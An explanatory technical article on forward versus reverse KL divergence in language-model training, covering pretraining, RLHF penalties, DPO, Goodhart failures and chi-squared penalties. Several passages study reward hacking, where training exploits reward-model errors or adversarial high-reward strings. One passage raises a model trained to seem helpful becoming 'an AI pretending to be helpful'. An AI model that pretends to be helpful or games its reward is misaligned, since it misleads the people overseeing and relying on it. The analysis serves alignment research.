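# Reverse KL divergence as a training loss for language models, and what it means for alignment

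## The two directions of KL divergence, and why pretraining uses the forward one

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers of language models use it as a training loss, adjusting a model step by step to shrink the divergence between its distribution over texts and a target distribution. The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so there are two possible losses. The forward KL averages over texts from the target, while the reverse KL averages over texts produced by the model in training.

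Training a modern chatbot usually involves both directions of KL divergence. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of documents, minimises the forward KL. Later stages often minimise the reverse KL. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model's answers earn scores and a penalty keeps the model close to where it started, and on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes and a stronger model grades each word. Developers also rely on these later stages for alignment, the work of getting a model to behave as people want, so any effects of the reverse KL also occur during alignment training.

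KL divergence comes from statistics. In *On information and sufficiency*, Kullback and Leibler (1951) generalised Claude Shannon's definition of information and used their measure to study how well observations let a statistician tell two populations apart. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' article *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* lists "directed divergence" among its names, which reflects its asymmetry. The reverse direction has long been used in variational inference, a family of methods that replace an unmanageable distribution with a simpler one.

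### Definitions

Here, a language model is a probability distribution over all finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet, the definition used in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025). In practice the symbols are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes the probability of each possible next token given the text so far (the prefix). The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given its prefix, and the probability of a special end symbol after the last token. A chatbot's distribution also depends on the user's prompt, which the formulas below omit.

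Write p for the target distribution, q for the model in training, and E_p[...] for an average over strings y that come from p. Then:

Entropy: H(p) = E_p[−log p(y)]

Cross-entropy: H(p, q) = E_p[−log q(y)]

Forward KL: KL(p||q) = E_p[log p(y) − log q(y)] = H(p, q) − H(p)

Reverse KL: KL(q||p) = E_q[log q(y) − log p(y)]

The quantity −log q(y) is large when the model gives y a low probability, so it measures surprise. Entropy is the average surprise of an observer who knows the true distribution p, and it is low when p nearly always yields the same thing. Cross-entropy is the average surprise of an observer who believes q while the text comes from p. The forward KL is cross-entropy minus entropy, which is the extra surprise from believing q instead of p. The unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms. Both divergences are zero when p and q are identical and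 positive otherwise, but neither is strictly a distance, because swapping the arguments changes the value and the triangle inequality fails.

Names and notation for the two directions vary between papers. If q is the model in training, the reverse KL is KL(q||p), with the model first. Amini and colleagues use p for the model in training and q for the fixed one, so the KL(p||q) in their section on training is the reverse KL. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, put the model first in every divergence and switch direction by changing a function inside the formula. Information theorists have a "reverse information projection" that minimises what machine learning calls the forward KL. The only safe way to tell the direction is to check which distribution the samples in the average come from. If they come from the model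 in training, the loss is the reverse KL.

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy on human-written text. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) writes this loss as KL(p||q) + H(p), where p is the distribution of the text, q is the model's distribution and H(p) is the entropy of the text. Since H(p) does not depend on the model, minimising the loss is the same as minimising the forward KL. The entropy is much larger than the divergence. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) estimates the entropy of its text at about 0.71 bits per byte, so a divergence of 0.1 bits per byte would be about a seventh of it. This estimate is the lowest average loss that any model in the comparison reached, so the true entropy could be lower and the true divergences correspondingly larger.

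### A worked example

Suppose a question has two good answers, A and B, and one bad answer, C. The target distribution gives A a probability of 0.50, B 0.49 and C 0.01. Suppose also that the model can represent only one of two distributions.

| | Target | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| Answer B | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Bad answer C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
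| Forward KL from the target, in nats | 0 | 1.57 | 0.35 |
| Reverse KL from the target, in nats | 0 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

Training with reverse KL leads to candidate 1, which almost always gives answer A and almost never gives B. Training with forward KL leads to candidate 2, which gives both good answers but also gives the bad one a third of the time.

One term decides each comparison. For candidate 1, the forward KL contains 0.49 × log(0.49/0.01), or 1.91 nats, because the target produces B about half the time and the model gives it a probability of only 0.01. The reverse KL weights the same mistake by the model's probability of B, so it contributes almost nothing. For candidate 2, the reverse KL contains 0.33 × log(0.33/0.01), or 1.15 nats, because the model produces a bad answer about a third of the time and the target almost never does. The forward KL weights that excess by only 0.01, the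 target's probability of the bad answer.

A mode is a region to which a distribution gives high probability, such as one way of answering a question. People call the reverse KL mode-seeking because a model trained with it can settle on some modes and leave others out. They call the forward KL mass-covering because it pushes the model to give probability to everything the target produces, even if that means covering other things as well. Candidate 1 is attractive for alignment because it gives the bad answer 1% of the time instead of 33%, but it also loses answer B.

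That result depends heavily on the example allowing only two candidates, though. A third candidate, (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), has a forward KL of 0.07 and a reverse KL of 0.14, so it beats both of the others under either loss. Reverse KL penalizes dropping a mode less than producing a lot of what the target avoids, but it doesn't reward dropping a mode as such. How often language models drop modes under this loss is an empirical question, and the answer is less clear-cut than the slogan suggests.

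### Zero-forcing and zero-avoiding

Each string contributes p log(p/q) to the forward KL, where p is the target's probability for the string and q is the model's. If p is fixed above zero and q approaches zero, this term grows without limit, so the model has to give some probability to every string that the target does. The forward KL is therefore called zero-avoiding. In the reverse KL, each string contributes q log(q/p), which grows without limit if q is fixed above zero and p approaches zero. The reverse KL is called zero-forcing because the model has to give zero probability to any string that has zero probability under the target.

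Either direction of KL divergence can be small while the other is infinite. If a model leaves out strings that carry a share m of the target's probability and keeps the rest in proportion, its reverse KL is exactly log(1/(1−m)). A model that omits half of the target's probability therefore has a reverse KL of only 0.69 nats, but its forward KL is infinite. If a model instead puts a share e of its probability on strings the target never produces and otherwise copies the target in proportion, its forward KL is log(1/(1−e)). A model that produces such strings 10% of the time has a forward KL of 0.11 nats and an infinite reverse KL.

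These infinities are rarer in practice than in theory, because language models turn their internal scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which never outputs an exact zero. The divergence between two ordinary models therefore involves very small probabilities and large logarithms but no division by zero. Infinities still arise when a hard rule excludes some texts from the target. Go and colleagues discuss targets of the form "the pretrained model's distribution, minus every text that contains a curse word". A softmax model always gives some probability to a curse word, and however small that probability is, the model's reverse KL from such a target is infinite. Training on the reverse KL then requires softening the rule or capping the loss.

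Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, describes the same contrast in terms of errors: minimising KL(q||p) tends to avoid false positives, which he calls "exclusive", while minimising KL(p||q) tends to avoid false negatives, which he calls "inclusive". In one of his examples, p describes two binary variables that are always equal, with both 0 with probability 1/4 and both 1 with probability 3/4. The approximation q treats the variables as independent, so it cannot match p. Minimising KL(p||q) gives each variable the correct individual probabilities, but q then produces impossible, unequal pairs 3/8 of the time. Minimising KL(q||p) rules out the impossible pairs, which q can only do by putting all its probability on one pair of values. The best solution makes both variables always 1, but an optimiser can get stuck at a worse local minimum where both are always 0. Minka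 concludes that no approximation is inherently superior and that the choice depends on which properties of p the user wants to preserve.

In that example the approximation cannot represent the target. Go and colleagues point out that when a model can represent the target, every divergence reaches its minimum of zero there. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, prove that the gradients of the two losses also agree to first order once the model is close to the target. Differences between forward and reverse training therefore arise when the model is too small for the target, starts far from it, or stops training early, which are all common in practice. Whether reverse KL drops modes depends on the model and the training run as well as the loss.

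### What each loss needs

Pretraining could in principle aim at the same target with the reverse KL. The obstacle is what the trainer has to know.

To lower the forward KL, a trainer takes samples from the target and raises the model's log-probability on them. The gradient doesn't include the target's probabilities, so samples are enough. Human text suits this method because it consists of samples from a distribution for which nobody has a formula. To lower the reverse KL, a trainer samples text from the model and needs to know how probable that text is under the target. A collection of documents doesn't provide that probability for a sentence that a half-trained model has just made up. Zucchet and Linderman describe pretraining as distillation from an implicit teacher that provides only samples, and they note that the reverse KL is unavailable in that setting.

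*Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025), a blog post, makes this precise with a short uniqueness proof. It concerns f-divergences, a broad class of measures that all have the form

D_f(p||q) = E_q[f(t)], where t = p(y)/q(y)

and f is a convex function, by the usual convention with f(1) = 0. The choice f(t) = t log t gives the forward KL and f(t) = −log t gives the reverse KL. Other choices give total variation and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is a symmetric relative of KL. (Go and colleagues list the two KL functions the other way round, because they put the model first.)

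The first step is to differentiate with respect to the model's parameters. The model q appears twice, once as the weight in the average and once inside t, and the product and chain rules give

∇D_f = Σ ∇q(y) [f(t) − t f′(t)],

with the sum running over all strings y. Next, replace ∇q by q ∇log q, and q by p/t. The sum turns into an average over samples from the target:

∇D_f = E_p[ (f(t)/t − f′(t)) ∇log q(y) ].

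A trainer who holds only samples from p can compute ∇log q(y), because the model is at hand. The trainer cannot compute t, because t contains p(y). So the weight in front has to be the same number c for every value of t:

f(t)/t − f′(t) = c.

Writing f(t) = t g(t) reduces this to −t g′(t) = c, so g(t) = −c log t + k and f(t) = −c t log t + k t. Convexity rules out a positive c, and c = 0 gives a measure that does not depend on the model. So c must be negative, which gives t log t, the forward KL, up to a scale factor and trivial terms. The term k t is trivial because the average of t under q is 1, so it only adds a constant to the divergence. Adding a constant to f is also trivial, because it changes the weight by a multiple of 1/t, and that part of the gradient averages to zero. For the reverse KL, the weight is (1 − log t)/t, and computing it requires knowing p(y).

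The proof is correct but covers less than its headline might suggest. It rules out every f-divergence except one, and the post itself points out that other kinds of loss exist, such as squared error. The squared distance Σ(q−p)² expands into Σq², minus twice the average of q over samples from p, plus a constant, and a trainer can compute the first two at each token without knowing p. It's also possible to estimate the ratio t with a second model and train on the estimate, which gets round the premise that samples are all there is. Still, the proof changes how one should read the standard practice. Pretraining uses the forward KL because text comes without probabilities. Its breadth of coverage may be welcome, but the proof gives no reason to think it is the best loss for the purpose, and the post raises the possibility that other divergences with better properties would just need different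 algorithms or more compute. (Its own early, accidental experiments with reverse KL pretraining ended in models whose outputs all looked alike.)

After pretraining, targets with computable probabilities become available. A teacher model can score any text, and so can a reward function combined with the starting model, which together define the implicit target of RLHF. The score need not be a normalised probability, because multiplying p by a constant only adds a constant to log p, and that constant averages out of the gradient. Go and colleagues work with targets of this sort, which can be evaluated on a given text but not sampled from directly. Much of variational inference has the same restriction, and mean-field methods, one of its standard families, minimise KL(q||p).

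A trainer can still use the forward KL when the target can be scored but not sampled. The trainer samples texts from the model and weights each one by p(y)/q(y) to correct for sampling from the model instead of the target. The resulting estimate is noisy because a few rare samples can carry very large weights. In the worked example, candidate 1 produces answer B once in a hundred samples, and that one sample carries a weight of 49.

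### Reverse KL as a policy gradient

The gradient of the reverse KL has a form that connects it to reinforcement learning. Amini and colleagues derive it for whole strings. Differentiate the sum Σ q(y) log[q(y)/p(y)], remembering that q appears both in front of the logarithm and inside it:

∇KL(q||p) = Σ ∇q(y) log[q(y)/p(y)] + Σ ∇q(y).

Probabilities always sum to 1, so the second sum is the gradient of a constant and vanishes. Replacing ∇q by q ∇log q in the first gives

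∇KL(q||p) = E_q[ (log q(y) − log p(y)) ∇log q(y) ].

Compare REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for training a model on rewards. To raise the average of a reward r(y), it lets the model (the "policy") produce y and moves the parameters along r(y) ∇log q(y). Lowering the reverse KL is the same procedure with the reward

r(y) = log p(y) − log q(y),

provided that the trainer treats r as a fixed number at each step. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, prove the corresponding statement for a single token and describe the reward as dense: it arrives at every token, whereas an ordinary reward for a maths problem arrives once, at the end.

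The reward has two terms, log p(y) and −log q(y). The first is high for text that is likely under the target. With this term alone, the best policy would always produce the single most probable string. The second is high for text that the model rarely produces, and its average is the model's entropy, so it rewards variety. The average total reward is highest when the model reproduces the target. Because of the entropy term, reverse KL also encourages diversity, which the word "mode-seeking" can obscure.

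The reverse KL's correction, however, depends on which texts the model samples. At candidate 1 the reward is −0.67 for A and 3.89 for B, so the correction rightly favours B, but 98 samples in 100 are A. For a softmax model, the average push on B's internal score is therefore only 0.045, about a tenth of the 0.48 under the forward KL. At candidate 2 the reverse KL gives the stronger push, lowering the bad answer's score with a strength of 0.86, against 0.32 for the forward KL. So even for a model that could reach the target exactly, the forward KL is faster at restoring a missing answer and the reverse KL is faster at suppressing a bad one. If a mode becomes rare enough, it may never appear among the model's samples, and the reverse KL then won't restore it.

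The training signal comes from how the sampling probabilities change with the model's parameters, so the code has to include that change explicitly, as the policy-gradient form does. Zucchet and Linderman show that the obvious implementation, which samples a token, computes log q − log p and differentiates that number, gives no useful gradient on average. The teacher's term, log p, doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so only ∇log q remains, and its average over the model's own samples is zero.

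### Whole responses, single tokens, and who writes the text

Nobody can exactly compute the KL divergence over whole responses, because the sum runs over infinitely many strings, so practitioners estimate it from samples. The plain estimate, an average of log-ratios, is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true value can't. Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by sampling only the prefixes and summing over every possible next token at each position. On a small GPT-2 model that they had tuned to write positive film reviews, both methods gave an estimate of 6.76, but theirs lowered the standard deviation of a one-sample estimate from 0.16 to 0.11.

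That trick works because of the chain rule for KL. The log-ratio of two response probabilities is the sum of the log-ratios of their tokens, and so

KL(q||p) = the sum over positions of E[ KL(q(next token | prefix) || p(next token | prefix)) ],

where the prefixes come from q. The forward KL splits up in the same way, except that the prefixes come from p. In both cases the first distribution in the bracket writes the text. A sequence-level reverse KL thus commits the trainer to text by the model in training, and a sequence-level forward KL to text by the target.

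At the token level, a trainer can compare two next-token distributions in either direction, whoever wrote the prefix. Zhao and colleagues and Zucchet and Linderman both insist on separating the choice of direction from the choice of who writes the prefix. In distillation, where a student model is trained to match a teacher model, Zhao and colleagues combine these two choices to obtain four methods.

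| | Forward KL at each token | Reverse KL at each token |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher writes the text | Ordinary distillation; with sampled teacher tokens as labels, supervised fine-tuning | A relative of offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed store of behaviour |
| Student writes the text | A relative of DAgger, an imitation method in which the learner acts and an expert corrects | On-policy distillation in its usual form |

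Training is on-policy when the text comes from the current model and off-policy when it comes from anywhere else. On-policy text helps because a student that has only seen the teacher's prefixes gets no guidance on what to do after its own mistakes. This reason is unrelated to how the loss treats modes. Since common practice pairs on-policy text with the reverse KL, people can easily credit one with the effects of the other, and an experiment that changes both at once doesn't show which one caused the result.

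Most implementations also depart from the sequence-level formula in how they compute the gradient. The student's early tokens affect which prefixes it meets later, so the exact gradient of the sequence-level loss gives each token credit or blame for the losses that follow it. Zucchet and Linderman observe that most methods drop this part and treat the prefixes as fixed. Suppose a student opens its answer in a way that is likely under the teacher, but then reliably writes something confused. The exact gradient would make that opening less likely, whereas the shortened gradient only compares the opening's probability with the teacher's. There are good reasons to drop the missing term, which is very noisy and takes a lot of compute to estimate. But the shortened updates do not in general follow the gradient of any well-defined objective, so a theorem about the sequence-level reverse KL does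 not carry over to token-level on-policy distillation without further argument.

Methods that learn from preferences or rewards also combine the direction of KL and the source of the text in different ways. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) sorts these methods by whether the model generates new responses during training, separately from the loss. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from a stored set of better and worse answers, so it is fully off-policy, although the goal behind it includes a reverse KL penalty. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model writes answers, a checker keeps the correct ones, and the trainer minimises plain cross-entropy on those, which makes it a forward KL method on the model's own text. Training can also be partly on-policy. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm,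 can take several steps on the same batch of responses, so after the first step the text comes from a slightly older version of the model.

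## Theorems about reward training with a KL penalty: what it aims at and what it guarantees

In reward training with a KL penalty, the reward and the reference model (the frozen earlier copy that the penalty keeps the model close to) implicitly define a target distribution. Maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL from that target. We can therefore calculate what perfect training would produce, and how much the penalty would protect the model if some of the reward scores were wrong.

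### The tilted distribution

Write q₀ for the reference model, r(y) for the reward of a response y, and β for the strength of the penalty. Training maximises

J(q) = E_q[r(y)] − β KL(q||q₀).

Now take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each one by exp(r(y)/β), and divide by the total so that they sum to one:

p(y) = q₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ q₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

This is the tilted distribution. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

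r(y) = β [log p(y) − log q₀(y) + log Z].

Substitute this into J and write out the penalty as an average:

J(q) = β E_q[log p(y) − log q₀(y) + log Z] − β E_q[log q(y) − log q₀(y)].

The log q₀ terms cancel, which leaves

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q||p).

Z depends on the reference model, the rewards and β, but not on the model in training. Maximising J therefore means minimising KL(q||p), and the best possible model is p.

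This derivation contains two reverse KL divergences that are easy to confuse. The penalty, KL(q||q₀), compares the model with its starting distribution, so it is zero before training and usually grows. KL(q||p) compares the model with its target distribution, and perfect training would reduce it to zero. Only KL(q||p) describes the whole objective, so if reward training is mode-seeking, the relevant modes are those of p.

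Here is a small example with three possible answers and β = 0.5.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| exp(reward/β) | 1 | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| Reference × exp(reward/β) | 0.600 | 2.217 | 0.739 |
| Tilted distribution (divided by Z = 3.556) | 0.169 | 0.623 | 0.208 |

The average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.83. The penalty at the optimum is 0.5 × 0.394, so J is 0.634, which equals β log Z. Answer B stays three times as likely as answer C, as in the reference model, because the two have the same reward. A model that always gave answer B would get the full reward of 1, but its penalty would be 0.5 × log(1/0.3) = 0.602. Its J would be 0.398, slightly below the reference model's 0.400.

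Weakening the penalty to β = 0.1 lowers the probability of the bad answer, A, to about 0.00007, while B and C have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. In the limit as β approaches 0, the result is the reference model restricted to its top-scoring answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same optimum. It uses the equation for r(y) above to write the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, so it needs no separate reward model (reviewed in Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*).

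### Reward training as Bayesian inference

The formula for p has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood of some piece of evidence. Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley built an argument on this. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues use that argument in *Interactions with other approaches* to ask whether a model could still be a text predictor after reward training, just conditioned on some new fact.

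Suppose a judge filters the reference model's answers, accepting every B and C but accepting each A with probability exp(−2), or about 0.135. The accepted answers follow exactly the tilted distribution in the table. The judge rejects about half of the answers, whereas a perfectly trained model would produce the same distribution directly.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley begin with what would happen without the penalty. The best model would then put all its probability on the highest-scoring response. If C earned 1.01 instead of 1, the ideal unpenalised model would give answer C every time, though the reference model preferred B by three to one. With the penalty at β = 0.5, the same change would only move the ratio of B to C from 3 to 2.94. More exploration would not prevent the collapse, and neither would a more accurate reward, because the collapsed model really is the optimum. On this account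 the penalty is what turns reward maximisation into inference. It also separates two questions that people tend to run together, namely whether p describes the behaviour they want and whether training gets anywhere near p. (Trained models often lose more variety than p would.)

Some critics see little reason to trust the reference model, since it mostly reflects internet text. They argue that if one answer is the best, a model that gives it every time is behaving correctly, and that a trainer who wants ten different drafts could reward variety directly. They still see the penalty as a useful hack that keeps the model exploring and stops it from changing faster than the reward model can follow. Defenders reply that nobody has a reward that is right about every possible text. They add that human writing already contains a good deal about what people value, so it is easier to specify a reward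 that only corrects the reference model than one that defines good behaviour from scratch.

This dispute is partly about what the model is for. An agent that acts in the world should usually take the best action it can find, and it is fine for it to do so every time. There is a better reason to keep a model close to its training data if its purpose is to predict or to represent what people know. The defenders' reply also gives up the claim that the penalty is valuable in itself. If the penalty is valuable because the reward has mistakes, its value depends on how well it limits the damage from them.

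Hubinger and colleagues raise the harder question of what the model ends up conditioned on. Rewarding helpfulness could produce a model conditioned on "This is a very helpful AI", but they point out that "This is an AI pretending to be helpful" would fit the same rewards. Likewise, rewarding images that raters find beautiful could produce a model of a more beautiful world, or of someone who wants the rater's approval. The algebra does not determine which condition results, because it fixes only the ideal distribution over responses to the training prompts. Different conditions can produce the same responses to those prompts while implying different behaviour elsewhere.

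They suggest having a person estimate the probability that a response has some property, and using the logarithm of that estimate as the reward. With β = 1, the tilted distribution is exactly the reference model conditioned on the property. With β = 0.02, it is what Bayes' rule would give after fifty independent observations of the same evidence, and a commenter on the post suspects that this is closer to what happens in practice. Where such estimates are unavailable, Hubinger and colleagues recommend at least bounding the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and R, training to the optimum can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most exp(R/β).

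### How much reward the optimum can gain

The tilted distribution also determines how far the average reward can rise. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the gain at the optimum is

E_p[r] − E_q₀[r] = β [KL(p||q₀) + KL(q₀||p)].

To prove this, we average the equation for r(y) over p, then over q₀, and subtract the second average from the first. The log Z terms cancel, leaving the two KL divergences. In the example they are 0.394 and 0.469 nats, which sum to 0.863. Half of that is 0.431, which matches the rise from 0.400 to 0.831.

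Earlier work used a rule of thumb that the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence. The identity reproduces that rule when rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, but gives other curves for other reward distributions. In the normal case, both divergences are σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2KL).

One can also estimate the gain before any training by sampling from the reference model and weighting each response by exp(r/β). Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this for a 1-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model that should answer harmful prompts safely. They compared the theoretical limit with the results of three training methods (PPO, GRPO and DPO) and of best-of-N, which samples N responses and returns the highest-scoring one. At every KL divergence tested, best-of-N came close to the limit,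 while the training methods fell well short of it.

That gap matters because a theorem about the optimum describes a model that these methods did not reach. At the high end, however, the agreement for best-of-N partly follows from the estimation method. The researchers used 10,000 samples per prompt, and with a very small β the estimate reduces to the best-scoring sample, which is also what best-of-10,000 returns.

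The same algebra applies when the reward used in training equals the true reward plus an error. The optimum is then the ideal one with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(error/β) and rescaled. Suppose the true reward of answer C in the example is 0. With correct rewards, C would have a probability of 3.4%. The mistaken reward raises this to 20.8% and lowers the average true reward from 0.76 to 0.62.

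As β shrinks, the multiplier for such errors grows exponentially, but the loss of true reward can't exceed the range of that reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the harm itself as growing exponentially. In the example, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.1 only increases the loss from 0.14 to 0.25, and the model trained on the mistaken reward still does much better than the reference model's 0.30. A serious loss requires an error that is large relative to β, on a response that the reference model rarely gives.

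### What a small KL divergence permits

Take an output that the reference model produces once in a million responses, and suppose training raises it to once in a hundred while scaling everything else down in proportion. The reverse KL from the reference is

0.01 × log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99/0.999999) = 0.08 nats.

A ten-thousandfold increase adds so little to the KL divergence because the divergence counts only the logarithm of the ratio and weights it by how often the model produces the output. The forward KL is smaller still, at 0.01 nats. If the KL divergence for the whole response can be as large as 10 nats, the model can produce the one-in-a-million output about 76% of the time.

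The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

χ²(q||q₀) = E_q[q(y)/q₀(y)] − 1.

For the same change it is about 100. (Huang and colleagues include a factor of one half in the definition, which makes it 50.)

Whether training would make this change depends on the reward. Suppose β is 0.1 and all other outputs have the same reward. The optimum gives the rare output a probability of 1% if its reward is 0.92 higher than the rest, and 50% if it is 1.38 higher, so a moderate error in the rare output's reward is enough to cause the change.

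Buck (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, doubted that RLHF is a worse way to make a model helpful than prompting or filtering. A commenter posting as davidad disagreed, arguing that raters mistake impressive-looking reasoning for sound reasoning. The two tend to go together in human text, and davidad argued that filtering keeps that correlation while reinforcement learning breaks it by optimising only for how impressive the reasoning looks. Buck replied that with a KL penalty the optimum is the original distribution reweighted towards answers the overseer likes, and saw no general reason for that to be worse than picking the best of N samples.

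Another commenter, Sam Marks, offered a toy model in which filtering does work better than training. The model mixes three components, one that is truthful and persuasive, one that is only truthful and one that is only persuasive, with weights that sum to one. Filtering for persuasive outputs also makes them more truthful on average. Training for persuasiveness without a penalty puts all the weight on the most persuasive component, which may be the one that is only persuasive. Paul Christiano pointed out that this model cannot represent the filtered distribution. The example therefore shows that Buck's reply assumes the network can get close to p, but Marks doubted that it explains the failures people see in RLHF.

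A third commenter, LawrenceC, gave an example that works even if the network can represent p. A million ordinary sentences have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the reward model mistakenly gives one adversarial sentence 100,000. A filter that accepts anything above 99 lets the adversarial sentence through about once in 10,000 acceptances. With a KL penalty, β has to be about 7,200 just to limit that sentence to half of all outputs. At that setting, the best ordinary sentence is only 1.4% more likely than the worst, so training has taught the model almost nothing useful. Capping rewards at 100 would fix the problem.

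Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a theorem about this kind of failure. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. The result depends on whether the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that as t grows, the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

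If the reward under the reference model is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, there are models with an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. One such model raises the probability of a reward above a high threshold t to c/t, where c is the desired increase in average reward. Those responses each score more than t, so this adds at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × log(1/P), where P is the original probability of exceeding t. Under a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

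For instance, if P is 1/t³, c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, the average reward rises by about 10 with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the tail shrinks exponentially, with P equal to exp(−t), the same construction gives a KL divergence of about 10 nats. The derivation of the tilted distribution also fails for heavy tails, because Z is infinite for every β and the penalised reward has no maximum.

If V is light-tailed, its average can barely improve when the KL divergence is tiny. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the measured reward can go to infinity while the true value ends up no better than the reference model's, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. Filtering has the same weakness under somewhat stronger assumptions. If X is independent of V and has a much heavier tail, the average V of accepted responses approaches its original value as the threshold rises. LawrenceC's filter did well because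 its threshold of 99 was modest.

These theorems prove that bad models with a small penalty exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training with a fixed β would increase both the reward and the KL divergence, in which case V might rise as well. A language model with a finite context window also has only finitely many possible inputs, so its rewards are bounded and can only be approximately heavy-tailed.

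Their measurements suggest that rewards have light tails. Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, although its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for adversarial strings with very high rewards, but the best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the space of possible strings, but it found nothing like the exploits in the theorem, which raise the reward a lot while adding little KL divergence.

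Light-tailed errors can still be unsafe if they depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that V grows without limit as β falls to zero if V and the error X are light-tailed and independent and V is unbounded. But the independence assumption is doubtful. They give a counterexample in which the error averages zero at every level of V but varies only among mediocre responses, so selecting for very high scores selects mediocre responses with large positive errors. They suspect that such dependence explains why earlier experiments found true quality falling under heavy optimisation even though reward models look light-tailed.

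Capping the reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but outcomes above the cap then all get the same reward, even when some are really better than others. That could be a serious mistake for a trading agent, whose actual profits are heavy-tailed.

### Chi-squared penalties

Since the chi-squared divergence reacts so much more strongly to rare outputs, two groups have proposed it as a replacement or a supplement for KL. The case rests on a short inequality. Suppose a reward model has a mean squared error of e² on the reference model's outputs. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its average absolute error on the trained model's outputs is at most

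e × √(1 + χ²(q||q₀)).

In the one-in-a-million case, if the reward model is wrong by 10 on the rare output and right about everything else, then e is 0.01 and the bound is 0.1005. The actual average error after training is 0.1, so the bound is nearly exact. Training has increased the average error by a factor of 10,000, from 0.00001, even though the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats.

Huang and colleagues study training from a fixed set of preference pairs. They change one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm, which adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. At the optimum, a response can be at most about 1 + R/β times as likely as under the reference model, instead of exp(R/β) times. When R/β is 10, the limit is about 11 instead of 22,026.

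Their main theorem compares the trained model with any model π the trainer might have wanted. The trained model's shortfall in true reward relative to π shrinks as √(C/n), where n is the number of preference pairs and C = 1 + χ²(π||q₀) measures how well the data cover π. In earlier results for plain DPO, the shortfall depends on how well the data cover the worst-covered model that training could choose, even if π is well covered.

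The theorem assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two responses' rewards determines the odds of preferring one to the other. It also assumes that the network can represent the new optimum and that the network's implied rewards are bounded. The bound contains a factor of exp(2R), which is large for any sizeable reward range, and the best β depends on quantities that Huang and colleagues do not know how to estimate from data. Limiting the ratio also limits what the model can learn to do. If the reference model finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, then with a limit of 11, the trained model will find one at most about 11 times in a million, however high the reward.

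Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make a weaker assumption about the reward. It only has to correlate with the true reward, with some positive correlation ρ, over the behaviour of the reference model. They then prove that

(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) × [(measured gain)/σ_measured − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)],

where each σ is the standard deviation of that reward under the reference model.

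The three-answer example satisfies the assumption. If C is actually worthless, the measured and true rewards have a correlation of 0.80, and the tilted distribution has a chi-squared divergence of 0.775 from the reference. The theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.20, and the actual gain is 0.32. In the one-in-a-million case with the same correlation, the measured reward would have to rise by about six standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement.

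There may be no model for which the bound guarantees an improvement, and using the bound requires estimating ρ, which depends on the true reward. The bound also applies to an ordinary KL-trained model if someone computes the chi-squared divergence after training, as the example shows.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared chi-squared and KL penalties, using a large reward model as a stand-in for the true reward and a smaller one for training. The reference model scored 16.37. With the best setting of each penalty, the median score over five runs was 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, 0.27, so in this experiment the choice of penalty mattered much less than having one.

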